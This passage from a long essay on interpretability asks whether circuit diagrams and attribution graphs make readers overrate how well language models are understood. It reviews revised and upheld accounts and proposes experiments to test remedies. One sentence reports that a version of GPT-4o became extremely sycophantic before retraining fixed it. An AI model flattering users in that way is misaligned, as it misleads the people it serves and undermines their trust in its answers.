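The researchers also compared the two kinds of graph on a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", which Gemma completes with "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that Gemma combines general grammar with some memorised text, while the cross-layer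 graph suggests that it has memorised the licence. People disagree in much the same way about whether Haiku reaches "Austin" by reasoning.

Nobody knows which account of Gemma is right. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a lookup table and that the extra step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. Their handmade network is also small enough to memorise every case easily, which a language model could not do for most of its tasks.

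Later evidence on the size of the problem is mixed. Zhuo and colleagues found that active features were most numerous in layer 16 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, whereas in GPT-2 they were concentrated in the first layer. But Qwen3-8B's last layer averaged fewer than one active feature per token, partly because features in earlier layers also wrote to it. Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but a commenter on their post who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 said it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

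If cross-layer transcoders tend to remove intermediate steps, the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph is more credible, because it appeared despite that tendency. The direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" are then more doubtful, because the transcoder may have created some of them by skipping steps. They may also be a real shortcut in Haiku. The published interventions are stronger evidence for the route through Texas than for or against a real shortcut.

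### What readers can tell from the figure

The researchers openly state nearly all of these limits themselves. Ameisen and colleagues publish graphs that failed, including the ones for Aunt Sally and the malware request, and explain what went wrong. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, says that the company's developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

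But most of these warnings are in the text, and people often see the figures without it. Even a reader who knows that a figure is simplified can't tell from it whether the missing part matters for the prompt it shows. An arrow from "Sally" to "say Sally" would look just like the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas", even though the first arrow leaves out the step that explains the answer.

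## Clear accounts of networks that later tests revised or upheld

Unlike most readers, researchers can test an account by going back to the network, and they have done so for several well-known accounts, most of them older than attribution graphs. Some turned out to be wrong, some incomplete, and a few largely right. Most of these cases involve text and scores more than pictures, so they are evidence about clear accounts in general.

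### A neuron for song titles

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined whether single neurons in its last layer had meanings. They used the common method of running many sentences through the model and reading the ones that activate a neuron most. When they took sentences from the question-and-answer website Quora, the top ones for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. Most people would have labelled it a song-title neuron.

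They then tried other collections of text. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to historical events introduced by a date. In novels, it responded most to people taking things out of pockets and bags.

To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences. They didn't know whether the set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons), or sentences picked at random.

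| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

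Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together and keeps each collection largely in its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will be near one another and similar. The annotators were therefore usually right that the sentences had something in common, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the neuron represented what they shared.

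But people also saw patterns that probably weren't there. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one of the two annotators found a pattern. Some of these patterns may have been real, because some topics are more common than others in each collection, but the annotators also differed a lot, with one finding about three times as many patterns per set as another.

Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some evidence of meaningful directions in BERT. For about 2 per cent of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily either more or less common as the neuron's activity rose, in all four collections. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs.

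Their advice to test labels on several collections of text has had some influence. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for example, uses prompts from at least two sources to study neurons that promote one particular next word. It acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text. The labels in an attribution graph can have the same problem, as the mislabelled addition features showed.

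### Induction heads

Each attention layer of a language model has several attention heads, which work separately. Some of them, called induction heads, help the model repeat sequences from earlier in the text. They probably perform the step missing from the "Aunt Sally" graph.

Suppose a text has already mentioned "Dursley", which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has now reached "Mrs. Durs". In the standard account, a head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the identity of the one before it, so "ley" is marked as following "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head finds the token with that mark and copies it, so the model predicts "ley" again.

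Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test accounts of how a network works. If, according to an account, some activity inside the model doesn't matter, researchers can replace it with the activity the model produces on an unrelated text. If the account is right, the model should perform as well as before.

*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* tests an account of the induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The researchers measured performance by the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. On tokens where induction was likely to help, the loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they gave the induction heads an unrelated text. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85 and 81 per cent for the correct token. The researchers then measured how much of the lost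 performance each version of the account recovered.

An attention head has three inputs that can be tested separately: the query, the keys and the values. The head matches its query against the key at each earlier position and copies the values from positions that match. The standard account includes a claim about each input.

| Version of the account | Query | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
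| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets the query and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves several first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats some of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account restored only 35 per cent of the difference. Each of its three claims does better than that on its own, but their errors compound, and multiplying the three shares gives about 36 per cent. A diagram of the account could therefore be a poor approximation overall even if each arrow were a reasonable one.

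The version that restored 91 per cent left several heads untouched, which made it less specific because it no longer included any claim about what those heads do. An account that left everything untouched would restore 100 per cent and explain nothing. The researchers preferred more definite claims, so they went on to the version that scored 86 per cent, which a further refinement brought to 89.

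The researchers also described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the original paper on induction heads and asked them to guess how much the standard account would restore, a step rarely taken in this literature. Their guesses were roughly right, so at least some of them knew that the account was far from complete.

This check was informal. The post does not report the guesses or how many people made them, and people may well guess low when they hear that someone has designed a hard test of their theory. Still, a student who had read only the standard account might have guessed 90 per cent, and the check is a reason not to assume that researchers believe everything in their simplest diagram.

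### Two names and a faithfulness score

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". In their account, some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer the model away from that name, and a last group copies "Mary" to the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this the most studied circuit in any language model.

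Wang and colleagues tested it by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how strongly the model still preferred the right name. If M is a token's score in the full model and F its score when only the circuit works normally, the circuit's faithfulness is

100 × (F(Mary) − F(John)) / (M(Mary) − M(John)).

A circuit that preserves the model's whole preference scores 100. In an invented example, if the full model favours "Mary" by 3 points and the circuit alone favours "Mary" by 2.4, the circuit scores 80. This score appears to be a property of the circuit.

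Miller and colleagues found that the score also depends heavily on how researchers do the disabling. They list six choices:

- the size of the parts, from whole layers to single features
- whether to disable a whole part, a single connection or an entire path
- what to put in its place, such as zeros, random noise, an average or activity from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token or only at some
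- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same methodological choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by disabling whole heads. Small and seemingly reasonable changes to the method often led to very different scores for this circuit and the others that Miller and colleagues tested.

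This happens because the task a circuit is tested on depends, in effect, on what researchers put in place of the disabled parts. If they use the parts' average output over many sentences of the same kind, they remove what differs between the sentences but keep what the sentences share, including the fact that the next word should be a name. The circuit then only has to choose between two names. If they use zeros, they remove the shared information too, so the circuit also has to supply that information itself.

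Faithfulness scores can also be far from 1, where 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit that scored 0.07 and another that scored 3.48, which means the second circuit's preference was more than three times as strong as the full model's. When the researchers included more features in a circuit, the score moved towards 1, though not steadily.

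None of this refutes the story about John and Mary. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the method as well as the circuit, and they ask researchers to state their claims more precisely. To interpret a diagram captioned "80 per cent faithful", a reader needs to know what the researchers did to the other parts of the model, but few readers outside the field would know to ask.

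### Activating a dormant pathway

Some researchers use a narrower form of activation patching, which copies only the activity along a single direction from a run on one prompt to a run on another. If the answer changes, they may conclude that the model represents the difference between the two prompts along that direction.

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that such a result can be an illusion, because the intervention may activate a pathway that is normally dormant. A small example shows how. Let u be a direction that differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the answer. Let d be a direction at right angles to u that would affect the answer but is the same on both prompts. Now suppose the researcher picks the direction halfway between them,

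v = (u + d)/√2.

If the activity on the two prompts differs by 4u, replacing the part of it that lies along v changes the activity by

(4u · v)v = 2u + 2d.

The 2d changes the model's answer, although d was the same on both prompts and so could not explain the difference between them. The researcher therefore gets the result the theory predicted but draws the wrong conclusion.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), they argued in part that an explanation found in this way is useful because it still lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side says what it wants from an explanation.

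Most readers of a circuit diagram want to know which parts the model uses when nobody intervenes. Someone who knows about v will be wrong about that, even though they can correctly predict what the model does when researchers patch v. The objection also matters for attribution graphs, because researchers often need strong interventions to change an answer, and these could in principle involve pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Dallas experiments.

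### How many circuits fit one small network

Méloux and colleagues list papers whose titles or texts refer to discovering "the circuit" for a task, which suggests that each behaviour has a single circuit. The phrase is weak evidence of what those researchers believed, since it is also the natural wording in English. Méloux and colleagues also determined whether a network's behaviour has only one valid explanation, in networks small enough to check completely.

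One study's main example is a network that computes XOR, meaning it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network and found 85 that reproduced the output perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical steps, such as "both inputs are 1" or "at least one input is 1". The circuits had about 536 such readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

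They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for parts of the network that behaved like their steps. Both fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether, so by the usual tests the network was following two different procedures at once.

When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to about 3,700 by the second. No network had only one circuit with only one interpretation.

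These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues print all 24 readings of one circuit. Many divide every neuron's activity at the same points and differ only in the name of a step. A neuron is "A or B" in one reading and just "A" in another, but the two names would differ only on a combination of inputs that never occurs. Grouping the readings by where they divide the activity leaves six groups. Even some of those differ because a neuron has three levels of activity, and a yes-or-no label has to merge two of them. Méloux and colleagues also count the same procedure in a different part of the network as a separate explanation.

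The basic result holds despite this objection, because there are still many different circuits and more than one procedure. Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why with an example. A network has one input, X. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. When either part is disabled, the other still gives the right answer every time. The two circuits are equally small and equally faithful, so a researcher who stops at the first one will publish a correct-looking diagram that omits half the mechanism.

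A different test reveals the omission. If the researcher forces A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a diagram containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts predicts every such case correctly. This is one reason to prefer interventions on individual boxes to a single score for the whole circuit. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing accounts.

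It is uncertain whether any of this applies to a language model. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, and a language model does many tasks with the same parts. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in bigger models should show why it would.

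They also accept that having several explanations may be harmless if people only want to predict or control a network. It is a bigger problem for people who want to understand one. Someone who sees the Dallas diagram will probably assume it shows *the* way Haiku gets to Austin, and would be less sure if it appeared beside three other diagrams that passed the same tests.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

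In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain that matched the task. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. With 10,000 locations and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 500 would pass by chance.

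*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a method finds a convincing explanation of such a network, its explanations of trained networks are weaker evidence than they seemed.

Several methods of interpreting neural networks can give plausible results even when a network's weights are random. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced a classifier. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that such maps can still look plausible after the classifier's weights are randomised. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from untrained language models.

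*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds some experiments with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a model's activity. If the probe succeeds, they often conclude that the model represents the property. The experiments compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. If n of the B random copies do at least as well as the trained model, the p-value is

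p = (1 + n)/(B + 1).

With 100 copies it can't fall below about 0.01, which is low enough for most purposes.

Probes for film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on copies of the model with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did clearly better than those on the random copies. In a different model, probes for the location of places gave a more encouraging result, since those on the last layers of the trained model clearly beat those on layers with random weights.

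A random network can produce such results because its input already has structure. Reviews that contain "wonderful" differ from reviews that contain "dreadful" before the network processes them, and some of that difference survives random processing. This probably also explains the features that Heap and colleagues found. A feature that is active on legal text may reflect a property of the text that any network would preserve, trained or not.

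An explanation of an untrained network can be correct, because a network that computes XOR by luck still computes it somehow. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for networks that happened to compute a logical function before any training. Their result shows that there are too many explanations, which is a different problem from finding an explanation where there is nothing to explain.

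*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that both problems arise because the evidence rarely determines a single explanation. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, along with how uncertain they are. This is sensible advice, but the paper comes from the same French research unit as Méloux and colleagues' study and relies on it heavily, so the two are not independent support.

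Comparisons with random networks cast less doubt on the Dallas diagram than on a probe, because an untrained model doesn't answer "Austin", and swapping one group of its features for another would not make it answer "Sacramento". But if the feature labels alone would look just as good on an untrained model, the diagram's credibility has to come from the interventions.

### Accounts that held up

The best-known success concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a one-layer transformer had learned to do this. The network treats each number as an angle. To add a and b when the numbers wrap around at p, it uses the identity

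cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa) cos(ωb) − sin(ωa) sin(ωb),

where ω is 2πk/p for some whole number k. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer. Repeating this for a few values of k and adding the scores makes the correct answer stand out.

Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's weights and activity, and confirmed their account by removing particular frequencies. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that some networks trained on the same task use a different procedure, but the original account still holds for the kind of network it describes.

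An account of how a tiny transformer checks whether brackets balance also held up well when tested. Causal scrubbing based on its main claims restored 88 to 93 per cent of the model's performance, compared with 35 per cent for the standard account of induction heads.

These tasks are exact, so researchers knew what a correct procedure would have to do. In modular addition they could also test every possible pair of numbers, which rules out the mistake with neuron 221, whose label fitted one sample of inputs but not the next. Most importantly, the account of modular addition is a formula that predicts which numbers should appear in the network, so researchers could have seen a mismatch if it were wrong. "Texas" is a much looser claim, because a feature that responds to Texan law, one that responds to Dallas and one that promotes the word "Texas" could all count as confirming it.

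The accounts that later tests upheld show that people can fully work out a procedure that a network has learned, which Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size might lead one to doubt. But these accounts come from small networks and tasks with a known right answer, so they don't provide much reassurance about diagrams of language models.

### Whether clarity delayed criticism or invited it

In these cases, clear accounts may have made researchers stop looking, as Trout's worry about the feeling of understanding would predict. Some evidence supports this. Seven studies used seven different methods to test circuits before Miller and colleagues asked how much the method mattered. Many studies also didn't compare the trained network with a random one, although this is an easy and obvious test.

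The other reading is that clarity exposed the accounts to criticism. Causal scrubbing could test the standard account of induction heads only because it included separate claims about queries, keys and values. An account such as "these heads help the model use context" would have survived because it was too vague to fail a test. The circuit for John and Mary attracted more scrutiny than any other, probably because it was so definite. Critics were often involved in the research themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the problem with neuron 221 in their own experiment, and Nanda contributed to both the account of modular addition and the warning about dormant pathways.

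The second reading fits these cases better, but they are a biased sample because they include only accounts that someone tested with interesting results. If a clear picture discouraged people from testing an account, that account would still look correct and would not appear on the list. To compare the readings fairly, researchers would have to collect many published circuits, with and without simple diagrams, and measure how long after publication each was first tested independently.

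An account can be clear because it is precise, like the claim that the query depends only on the current token. That precision made the claim testable, and this kind of clarity helps critics a great deal. A diagram can also be clear merely because it has few boxes and familiar labels, which mostly helps readers follow along. These histories don't separate the effects of the two kinds of clarity.

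None of these cases can show that researchers overrated their understanding, because nobody recorded how sure they were. The guesses about induction heads are the closest thing to a measurement, and they suggest that the experts involved were fairly well calibrated. Inferring overconfidence from a later revision may be hindsight, since the researchers may have published a rough first version and expected others to improve it.

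Researchers who defend the field have mostly answered other criticisms. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to six sceptical claims, including that interpretability is impossible, that it amounts only to analysis and that it doesn't lead to better models. He points out that people built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. Potts has a stake in the field, since he co-wrote the reply about dormant pathways with Wu and others and calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas. But he makes a significant concession on safety, which is that when a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without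 using circuits as far as the public knows.

The six claims do not include the claim that interpretability makes people think they understand more than they do, but one of Potts's examples is relevant to it. He credits the discovery of induction heads with helping engineers design better models of another type. The simple account of those heads may have restored only 35 per cent of the performance they provide, but it was evidently good enough to be useful. Engineers can therefore benefit from an account that leaves out most of what a network does, so their success is not evidence that the account is complete.

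## Ways to reduce the overestimate and how to test them

An incomplete account does little harm to readers who know roughly how much it leaves out. Researchers could make readers guess before they look. They could also draw what is missing, or publish a score for how well the account predicts new cases. Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods on readers of circuit diagrams. The evidence comes from other tasks, and most of it concerns over-reliance rather than perceived understanding.

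### Guessing before looking

Before seeing the Dallas diagram, readers could write down how Haiku might get from "Dallas" to "Austin". Comparing their guess with the diagram should limit hindsight bias, because they have a record of what they thought before they saw it. Trying to explain something also tends to lower people's ratings of how well they understand it.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such steps on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but picked the wrong ingredient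 to replace a quarter of the time. In the forcing conditions, people had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

These are the results for the meals where the AI picked the wrong ingredient:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

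When the AI was wrong, forcing helped a good deal, though people did better still with no AI. Over all the meals, forcing made almost no difference: people chose the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without. Since the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on those meals, where people's extra caution was misplaced.

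Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, but the evidence is mainly a correlation between liking or trusting the system more and doing worse when it was wrong. People found the forcing designs more complex, but average liking and trust were only slightly lower with them, and neither difference was significant. A researcher who chose between versions of a circuit diagram by asking colleagues which they preferred could easily pick the less useful one.

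The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the study can't show that making a guess works better than waiting. It also didn't measure how well people thought they understood anything. The most relevant evidence on that comes from research on teaching that Buçinca and colleagues cite. Students learned more from demanding, active lessons, even though they thought they learned more from easy, passive ones. A remedy for overrated understanding should likewise raise test scores more than it raises people's ratings of their own understanding.

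Later studies of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) gave people only part of an explanation so they would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points. In a second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Blanking out boxes in a circuit diagram for readers to fill in may therefore be worse than showing the whole diagram, at least when readers can check it.

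*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to predicting an intervention. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some did both and some did neither. People who considered assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered changes, but neither group differed significantly on this measure from people who had no questions. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful.

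Even the advantage of the assumptions questions is uncertain, because a regression analysis in the same study links them to *less* accurate feedback. That analysis also reverses which tasks were hardest, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded its outcome backwards.

Results from medicine are similarly mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which training in cognitive errors helped mental health professionals diagnose bipolar disorder in written cases. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors. Training people to be careful is different from building a pause into the task, so a question on the same page as a circuit diagram might help more than a warning about such diagrams in a university course.

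Asking readers to guess the result of an intervention takes them a minute or two and is worth trying. It would probably work better if they then found out whether they were right, and authors can often tell them because they have already recorded the results. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to make checking easy. In five studies with 731 people, over-reliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. The researchers suggest that some explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because they don't make checking easy enough.

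An interactive diagram could let readers click on the "Texas" features, predict the model's answer without them, and then see the recorded answer. But PatchLens also lets people run interventions, and its users were not clearly better calibrated than users of the other tool.

### Drawing the gaps

Figures could show several kinds of missing information that readers now have to find in the text. For example, a replacement score of 0.61 means that 39 per cent of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, so a designer could draw these nodes as one grey box that takes up 39 per cent of the area given to sources of influence. For a redrawn figure, the designer would first have to count everything left out as an error and recalculate, as Ameisen and colleagues did for pruned graphs. In the invented example in which 38 per cent of the influence survives every stage, the grey box would take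 up 62 per cent of that area.

Attention needs its own mark in the diagram, because holding it fixed leaves no error node. Arrows that show information moving from one word to another could have a hatched section for the unexplained step. A solid line could mean that researchers intervened on the original model and saw the predicted change, while a dashed line could mean that they only computed the connection. The arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" would be solid, and a direct arrow from "Dallas" to "say Austin" would be dashed. Caveats could go beside the part they concern, so that "this prompt only" appears next to the arrows instead of in a section on limitations.

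Each of these design suggestions could mislead readers. They may think a grey box is a component with its own function, or that its size shows the share of the model's behaviour nobody can explain. They may also treat solid arrows as proven, although intervening on neighbouring boxes almost guarantees the expected effect. And they may soon stop reading a caveat that appears on every figure, because people stop noticing warnings they see often. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites research by Vance and colleagues on how people tune out security warnings, and *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

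Researchers have tested only loosely related designs. In one of Buçinca and colleagues' conditions without forcing, people who saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever the AI was unsure did no better than people who saw only the explanation. A number alone may therefore do little, although this one described how reliable a suggestion was, not how much of a mechanism was missing. Buçinca and colleagues also cite research on charts in which visual difficulties improved comprehension and memory, even though people didn't necessarily prefer them. That gives some reason to think a figure with visible gaps could teach more than a clean one.

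Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, changed the colours of heatmaps that show which parts of a picture influenced an image classifier. Across 455 people, average accuracy was 51 per cent and average confidence 73 per cent, a calibration gap of about +0.22 if the two scales are comparable. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a colour scheme designed for people with colour-vision deficiency did not narrow the differences in confidence and effort between participants with and without visual impairments, and sometimes widened them. Since a sensible change to a display can fail, it isn't safe to assume that drawing error nodes will make readers better calibrated.

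### Scoring the account

Authors could also publish a test score with each diagram. For example, they could show the diagram to 30 people and ask them to predict the results of 12 interventions and the model's answers to 12 new prompts, with four options each time. The caption might report that readers averaged 9 correct predictions for the interventions but only 5 for the new prompts, when guessing would average 3 (the numbers are invented). Later readers would then know that the diagram is a better guide to the prompt it describes than to others. This test takes more work than writing a caveat, and authors can't safely replace the readers with a language model.

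A prediction score doesn't show whether an account is a good explanation in other ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose criteria for choosing between explanations, partly because two research teams had published inconsistent accounts of what appeared to be the same model. To count as mechanistic interpretability at all, an explanation must concern the model itself, refer to real parts of it, give a step-by-step causal account and make testable predictions. They then list "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The main ones apply to the Dallas circuit as follows:

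| Virtue | Meaning | Question about the Dallas circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits the data researchers used to build it | Does it produce "Austin" on this prompt? |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts data they did not have | Does it predict the answers for other cities? |
| Co-explanation | Accounts for observations together better than one at a time | Does the same "say a capital" group also work for Oakland? |
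| Simplicity | Has few parts or a short description | How long is a full description of every box? |
| Hard to vary | No small change would improve it | Would renaming a box make its predictions worse? |
| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles | Does it follow from a rule about how models recall facts? |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define most of these mathematically. For observations x₁ to xₙ and an explanation E, co-explanation is

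log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ].

Suppose an explanation assigns each of two results a probability of 0.5, but assigns both together a probability of 0.4 because it traces them to the same features. If the results were independent, their joint probability would be 0.25, so the explanation's score is log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47. An explanation that has to account for each prompt separately scores 0.

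An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit to it increases log P(x | E) − k(E), where x is the data and k measures complexity. One way to test this is to change the labels in a circuit diagram. If replacing "say a capital" with "say a place" changes no predictions, the word "capital" adds nothing to the explanation.

Circuit researchers already use some related criteria. Besides being faithful, a circuit should be complete, meaning it still behaves like the model when researchers disable the same parts in both, and minimal, meaning it has no unnecessary parts. If C is the circuit, M the model and F a measure of performance, completeness requires

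|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every set of parts K in the circuit.

In the network with two identical copies, A and B, a circuit containing only B would fail this test, because disabling B leaves the circuit with no working parts while the full model can still use A. Checking every set is impractical for big circuits, though. Seven boxes have 128 possible sets, and 55 nodes have about 36 quadrillion.

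Ayonrinde and Jaburi think circuit explanations do poorly on co-explanation and lawfulness, because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits to expect. An author could address this by showing which boxes in a diagram recur on other prompts.

The framework has no rule for trading one virtue against another, and its treatment of simplicity is unsettled, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. The seven-box diagram is much simpler than the full graph if simplicity is measured by the number of parts, but it might not be if simplicity is measured by the length of a description that has to list every feature in each box. Simplicity is also one suspected reason that diagrams feel more complete than they are. Scoring explanations this way could therefore improve them without making readers better calibrated, and nobody has tested whether it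 does either.

### The missing experiment

An experiment on circuit diagrams could test the original worry and one of the remedies together. Everyone would read the same introduction to features, boxes and arrows, including the same sentence about what researchers have found out. Each novice would then see accounts of four circuits in one randomly assigned form:

- **Text:** sentences containing everything in the clean diagram.
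- **Clean diagram:** the usual boxes and arrows.
- **Diagram with gaps:** the same figure with error nodes, untested arrows and missing attention drawn in.
- **Random diagram:** a similar-looking figure made from a network with random weights.

To make the random diagram, researchers could trace what contributes to an untrained network's score for "Austin", even though the score may be low and the network wouldn't give that answer. They would label the network's features by the usual procedure and choose boxes whose labels seem relevant to the prompt. A separate group should check that these labels look as plausible as the real ones, because otherwise participants could reject the diagram just for being odd. Researchers would have to tell participants afterwards that the diagram was meaningless.

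Before reading, participants would report how much they know about language models and whether they think such models reason. After each account, they would rate how well they could explain the steps inside the model and predict what happens when researchers change one. They would then take the test, without having seen the questions. A third of the questions would cover interventions along drawn arrows, a third would cover routes the clean diagram omits, and a third would ask for the model's answers to new prompts. For all four groups, the answer key would come from running the original model. Participants would also rate their confidence in each answer, which would show whether they know which parts they understand.

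The text and the clean diagram contain the same information, so a difference between those groups would come from the format. The diagram with gaps contains more information, so if it improved calibration, the added information might be the cause. This could be tested by adding a fifth group that reads about the gaps in words.

### How many people it needs

A study needs enough people to detect an effect worth caring about. For two equal groups, the number in each is

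n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5 per cent significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.3,

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 175.

Four groups would therefore need about 700 novices. If the researchers planned three comparisons and divided the 5 per cent significance level among them, they would need about 233 people per group, or 932 in all. Online recruitment makes either number feasible.

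A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is modest but plausible. For example, Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 0.36 standard deviations. If calibration gaps vary about as much as they probably did in the PatchLens study, 0.3 standard deviations is between 0.07 and 0.10 on the scale from −1 to 1. An experiment with about 30 people in each group, as in that study, has an 80 per cent or better chance of detecting a difference only if it is roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more.

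It would be very hard to recruit 700 specialists. Each one could instead see all four forms, with a different circuit in each, so that researchers compare people with themselves. If ρ is the correlation between one person's calibration gaps in two forms, the total number needed is

n = 2(1 − ρ)(z₁ + z₂)² / d².

That gives about 88 specialists if ρ is 0.5 and 53 if it is 0.7. The circuits would have to be unpublished, since otherwise some specialists would know the answers. Someone who has just seen a diagram with its gaps drawn in may start looking for gaps in the clean one, so researchers should vary the order of the forms and check whether the results hold for the first account each person saw.

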